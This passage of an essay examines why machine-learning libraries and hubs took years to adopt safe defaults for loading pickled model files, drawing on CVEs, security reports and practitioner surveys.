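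| TensorFlow's security policy, about 2018 | Programmers who read the policy | TensorFlow's developers | High, because some legitimate models need file access | None | Users should run strangers' models in a sandbox | No change |
| NumPy's CVE, January 2019 | NumPy's maintainers and Linux distributors | NumPy's maintainers | Low, because the switch already existed | None | The maintainers doubted it was a flaw but changed the default | 3 |
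| Trail of Bits' report, January 2021 | PyTorch's maintainers | PyTorch's maintainers | Moderate, because they had to write a new loader | None | They would consider more warnings, and users were responsible | 45 |
| Three demonstrations, August to December 2022 | Hackers, machine learning practitioners and corporate security staff | PyTorch's and Hugging Face's developers | Moderate, because some old files would stop loading | None | A scanner, safetensors and an optional safe loader appeared in the same months | 23 to 27 |

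For NumPy, 95 days passed between the CVE on 16 January 2019 and the release on 21 April. For PyTorch, 1,379 days, or just over 45 months, passed between Trail of Bits' private report on 25 January 2021 and 4 November 2024, when PyTorch announced the new default for its development builds. People who used ordinary releases waited 48 months, until version 2.6. The count for the 2022 demonstrations also ends on 4 November 2024.

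The gap between 3 and 45 months depends partly on where the count starts. NumPy had offered a switch for refusing pickles since 2015, more than three years before its maintainers made refusal the default. PyTorch introduced a safe loader in October 2022 and made it the default about two years later, so PyTorch was faster if the count starts when the safe option became available.

### No known victims

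People with limited time tend to deal first with attacks they have already seen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) found this attitude in industry. The researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organizations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. One security analyst was mainly worried about phishing emails and malware, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

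The interviews were about adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks such as corrupting a model's training data, fooling it with specially designed inputs, or copying it by studying its answers. The researchers also showed interviewees two attacks that are closer to malicious model files: attacking the machine learning supply chain and exploiting software dependencies. When asked which single attack would affect their organization most, ten chose corrupted training data and nobody chose the supply chain or dependency attacks. They could pick only one, so they may still have thought the others were harmful.

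The lack of known victims may explain why few people treated the risk from model files as urgent, but it cannot explain why some developers acted and others did not, since neither group knew of a victim. NumPy's maintainers changed their default anyway, and Hugging Face's scanner, safetensors and PyTorch's optional loader all existed by the end of October 2022, before HiddenLayer reported the first pickles that it believed attackers had made.

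PyTorch's developers cited the sabotage at ByteDance as an example when they announced the new default, but they had already decided to make the change. PyTorch had been warning users about the change since version 2.4, which came out in July 2024, three months before ByteDance confirmed the case.

### Responsibility left to users

TensorFlow's developers told users to sandbox models from strangers, and PyTorch Hub's maintainers told Trail of Bits that users had to check where a model came from. Leaving these precautions to users was still common in 2025. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* compares five popular libraries and five hubs. Every library documented at least one way of saving a model that could run arbitrary code when loaded. Hugging Face was the only hub that documented any scanning of uploaded files.

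But maintainers who hold users responsible can still change the software. One NumPy maintainer was open to giving `load` a safer default despite thinking that the function was working as designed.

In a more recent example, the researchers who compared the libraries also found that Keras silently ignored its safe mode when a user loaded a model in the older HDF5 format. Google's security team marked their report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary. The researchers then went to Keras's developers, who extended safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3.

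Leaving security to users works only if they know about the risk and accept responsibility for it. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow to be secure already. They attributed this to the analysts' assumption that large companies like Facebook and Google would have tested the software they released.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, found people relying on cloud providers in a similar way. They ran an online survey from July to October 2020 and analyzed the answers of 83 practitioners, most of them working in Europe. One respondent trained and stored models with outside services and hoped that "their default security support is enough to protect my models and data".

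Others left the job to coworkers. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) held interviews averaging 80 minutes with 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Asked who should defend a model, one replied, "It's not my problem, actually", and said it was the security programmer's job. Others named the IT department, the web developers or the owner of the company.

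Maintainers left the checking to users, while some users assumed that the maintainers, a cloud provider or a security team had done it. This explains the delay better than the maintainers' position alone, because it also shows why nobody else did the checking.

### The cost of breaking old files

Compatibility was the biggest obstacle for scikit-learn, because a loader that blocked pickles would also have blocked its models. In 2022 Hugging Face introduced Skops, an alternative that describes a scikit-learn model in JSON and requires the user to approve any object type not already trusted. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports three ways to bypass these protections and run code. The Skops developers have since fixed all three. A format that can rebuild almost any object is hard to secure, even if its files are plain text.

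Compatibility explains only part of PyTorch's 45-month delay. For about the first 21 months, PyTorch had no safe loader, and for about the next 24 it had one that users had to turn on. In the second period, PyTorch's developers had good reason to fear that making the safe loader the default would break people's programs. That fear does not explain the first period, because adding an optional loader would not have broken anything.

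An on-screen warning would not have broken anything either. PyTorch could have shown a similar one in 2021, but did not add a warning until version 2.4. PyTorch's *Add warning for weights_only (#129239)* added a message that `torch.load` is using Python's pickle module "implicitly", which suited people who had never knowingly chosen pickle.

NumPy's change did break some programs, and its maintainers made it anyway. By then they had both a working switch and a CVE, and no other library in this comparison had both:

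| Library and period | Safe option ready? | CVE for the default? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy, 2015 to January 2019 | Yes | No | No change in more than three years |
| NumPy, from January 2019 | Yes | Yes, disputed | Changed in 95 days |
| scikit-learn, from May 2020 | No | Yes, disputed | No change |
| PyTorch, January 2021 to October 2022 | No | None known | No change |
| PyTorch, from October 2022 | Yes | None known | Changed after about two years |

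None of the three libraries changed its default before it had a safe option, and the fastest change followed a CVE. A CVE was apparently not essential, since PyTorch changed its default without one. Three libraries are too few to prove a general rule.

### Weights as data

People who think a model file is just a list of numbers have no reason to fear loading it. A Stack Overflow question about whether .pth files were "just the weights" suggests that some people were unsure, but a survey in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* provides better evidence. The researchers recruited people through social media and direct contact, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 62 who finished, the 53 who had loaded or shared models looked at four short programs that loaded a shared model, rated how comfortable they would be running each one, and gave reasons for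 any discomfort.

| Setting in the program | Average comfort, from 1 to 10 | People concerned about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

In 2025, after years of publicity, 25 of the 53 people did not express concern about code execution when weights-only loading was off. Nine of the 53 specialized in cybersecurity.

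A malicious file can run code when either setting is off, but 16 fewer people were concerned about PyTorch's. The names may be part of the reason, as the researchers suggest. Turning off "safe mode" sounds dangerous, while `weights_only=False` sounds like it describes the file's contents. If so, many people judged the risk by the setting's name rather than by how the loader works.

The researchers describe their results as indicative because the sample was small. The survey also can't show what people believed in 2015 or 2021, although awareness was probably lower then.

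Siddiq and colleagues found similar confusion about Transformers' `trust_remote_code` setting. They searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face for discussions of this setting and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, and sorted the 612 relevant ones by the concerns developers raised. Many users thought that turning the setting on only let the library read a model's metadata, when it lets the publisher's code run. Others understood the danger, so they avoided the setting and copied and edited model files by hand.

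These discussions are about separate code files, not pickles, and they come from people who had already run into the setting. The two researchers who selected the posts agreed only moderately often on which to keep. The study is better evidence that such misunderstandings exist than of how common they are. Even so, some people misread a setting with "trust" and "code" in its name, which is a much clearer signal than the name `torch.load`.

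Mistaken beliefs help explain why users loaded strangers' files, but not why maintainers kept unsafe defaults. The maintainers of TensorFlow and PyTorch knew that a model file could run code. NumPy's files look more like plain data than any model file does, yet NumPy's default changed soonest after a warning.

### Two fields that rarely met

Slaviero spoke to penetration testers, and Trail of Bits presented Fickling at a hacker conference. Few people who loaded models would have been in either audience.

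The interviews by Mink and colleagues show that security and machine learning staff sometimes had little contact even within one company. A data scientist at a bank said the two teams lived in "two different sets of worlds" and had never worked on a project together. Another participant considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Only one of the 21 participants had colleagues who specialized in the security of machine learning. When participants described the talks and competitions their companies organized for staff, nobody mentioned the security team taking part.

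Formal education did little to close the gap. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 30% of practitioners had learned about machine learning security at university, while 73.5% had learned through practice. About a quarter had never heard of any of the four attacks the survey described, although 65% said securing models was important or very important. Practitioners who considered security more important did not know more about it.

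However, neither study covered code hidden in model files. The four attacks in the survey were extracting data from a model, impersonating someone to it, corrupting its training data and evading its detection. Mink and colleagues explicitly excluded attacks that also affect other software. Both studies are therefore evidence of a gap between the two fields, but not of what people thought about pickle.

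The way researchers divided the subject may have made the problem easier to miss. Unsafe loading is an ordinary software flaw, so specialists in attacks on machine learning could leave it to conventional security teams, who often had little contact with the people loading models. This is an inference, but *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews in industry, gives it some support. Participants largely accepted ordinary security threats as real but were more doubtful about attacks aimed at machine learning. All thirteen who mentioned defenses named at least one conventional measure, such as passwords, encryption or sandboxing. They might have taken a malicious pickle seriously if somebody had described it as malware.

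The distance between security and machine learning cannot explain why warnings changed little even when they reached machine learning developers. scikit-learn's warning came from inside machine learning and appeared in the documentation that taught people how to save a model. Trail of Bits wrote directly to PyTorch's maintainers, who kept the default for almost four more years.

Several practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted popular libraries and cloud platforms to provide defenses they could simply import. Better communication alone might have achieved less than a safer default, because these practitioners expected protection to come with their tools.

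### One dominant hub

Hugging Face could do things that no single library could. It scanned uploads, offered publishers automatic conversions to safetensors, and made its own loading software prefer the safer copy. It was also much larger than PyTorch Hub. Siddiq and colleagues counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face and 26 on PyTorch Hub. PyTorch Hub's maintainers did not host the models, so they could not have converted the files themselves.

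This explains the events of 2022 fairly well, including why safetensors spread when earlier advice to avoid pickle had not. But it's unclear when Hugging Face became dominant, so it's also unclear whether it acted as soon as it could.

The lack of a central hub does not explain the delay in libraries, which could change their defaults without one, as NumPy did in 2019. Nearly everyone who loaded a PyTorch file used `torch.load`, directly or through another library, so PyTorch's maintainers already controlled how those files were opened. Google developed TensorFlow and ran TensorFlow Hub, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found no documented security measures on that hub in 2025.

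A dominant hub can also give people too much confidence. Of the 53 people in the survey, 39 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face. The same researchers uploaded two malicious Skops files to Hugging Face with its permission. None of the site's scanners supported the format, and Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe".

### Whether the warnings were heeded slowly

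The warnings may have changed more than they appear to have. By 2018, NumPy had its switch, scikit-learn its warning and TensorFlow its policy. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)* cites one of the 2021 requests for a safer loader, and Hugging Face's page on its scanner recommends older articles about pickle. PyTorch then gave users about two years to try the new loader before making it the default. Fewer than one in ten of the popular repositories created since mid-2025 contain a pickle. On this view, large projects properly handled a change that could break other people's work.

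This account is fair for the period after 2021, when particular warnings have documented links to particular changes. PyTorch's and Hugging Face's developers did not ignore the problem.

The need to keep old files working does not explain the previous ten years well. When PyTorch's developers chose pickle, years after Slaviero's talk, they had no old files to protect, so choosing another format would have been easier then than at any time since. Before 2019, other projects mostly added text to their documentation without changing the software.

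The period from January 2021 to October 2022 is harder to judge. Developers who are slowly acting on a warning usually leave some sign of it, such as a plan or an argument about compatibility. NumPy's maintainers argued about compatibility in public. The known evidence from PyTorch is two unanswered requests and one new warning about a different module, though its developers may have discussed the matter privately.

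Waiting also made the eventual change harder, because people kept publishing pickles. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face were available only as pickles. They also counted more than 500 pickle-only models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

### The case that inaction was reasonable

A muted response is defensible even if the warnings were correct. For much of this period, people loaded models they had trained themselves or obtained from developers whose code they already ran. Those developers could already run code on the user's machine, so a malicious pickle would not let them do anything new. Siddiq and colleagues found that all 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub depended on the publisher's own code.

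Many models were also research projects that seemed unlikely to attract an attacker. One practitioner told Boenisch and colleagues, "I never thought about securing my machine learning systems", mainly because they were for research, not a product.

Later events further support this defense. Fifteen years after Slaviero's talk, the confirmed harm from malicious model files is small, and a safer format would not have stopped the cryptocurrency mining of 2026. If maintainers had spent 2015 replacing pickle, they might have prevented very little damage.

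The argument is convincing for PyTorch Hub and for files that people made themselves, but much less convincing for Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in only 36,697 of its repositories, or 1.74%. People who load a model from any other repository normally run code from a library such as Transformers and take only the model's files from the publisher. If one of those files is a pickle, it lets a stranger run code on their computer, which the stranger could not otherwise do. These counts are from 2025 and cover repositories rather than downloads, and there is no similar figure for 2021. Still, Hugging Face had become a place where users often did not run the publisher's code.

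Knowing a model's source doesn't always help either. Trail of Bits warned that an attacker can tamper with a legitimate model, and the attacker can also be a colleague, as at ByteDance.

The lack of known victims is also weaker evidence for the years before Hugging Face started scanning pickles, because few people were looking. Siva Kumar and colleagues reported that 22 of the 25 organizations that gave a clear answer lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, none of whom monitored models for attacks. However, once a program launched by a pickle is running, it is ordinary malware, which companies do look for. Several years of scanning have also uncovered few victims, which makes it less likely that there were many earlier ones.

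Low risk and trusted sources are good reasons to keep an old default while people adjust, but not to withhold an alternative. An optional loader and an on-screen warning would both have helped the minority who loaded strangers' models, but PyTorch's users waited about 21 months after Trail of Bits' report for the loader and about 42 months for the warning.
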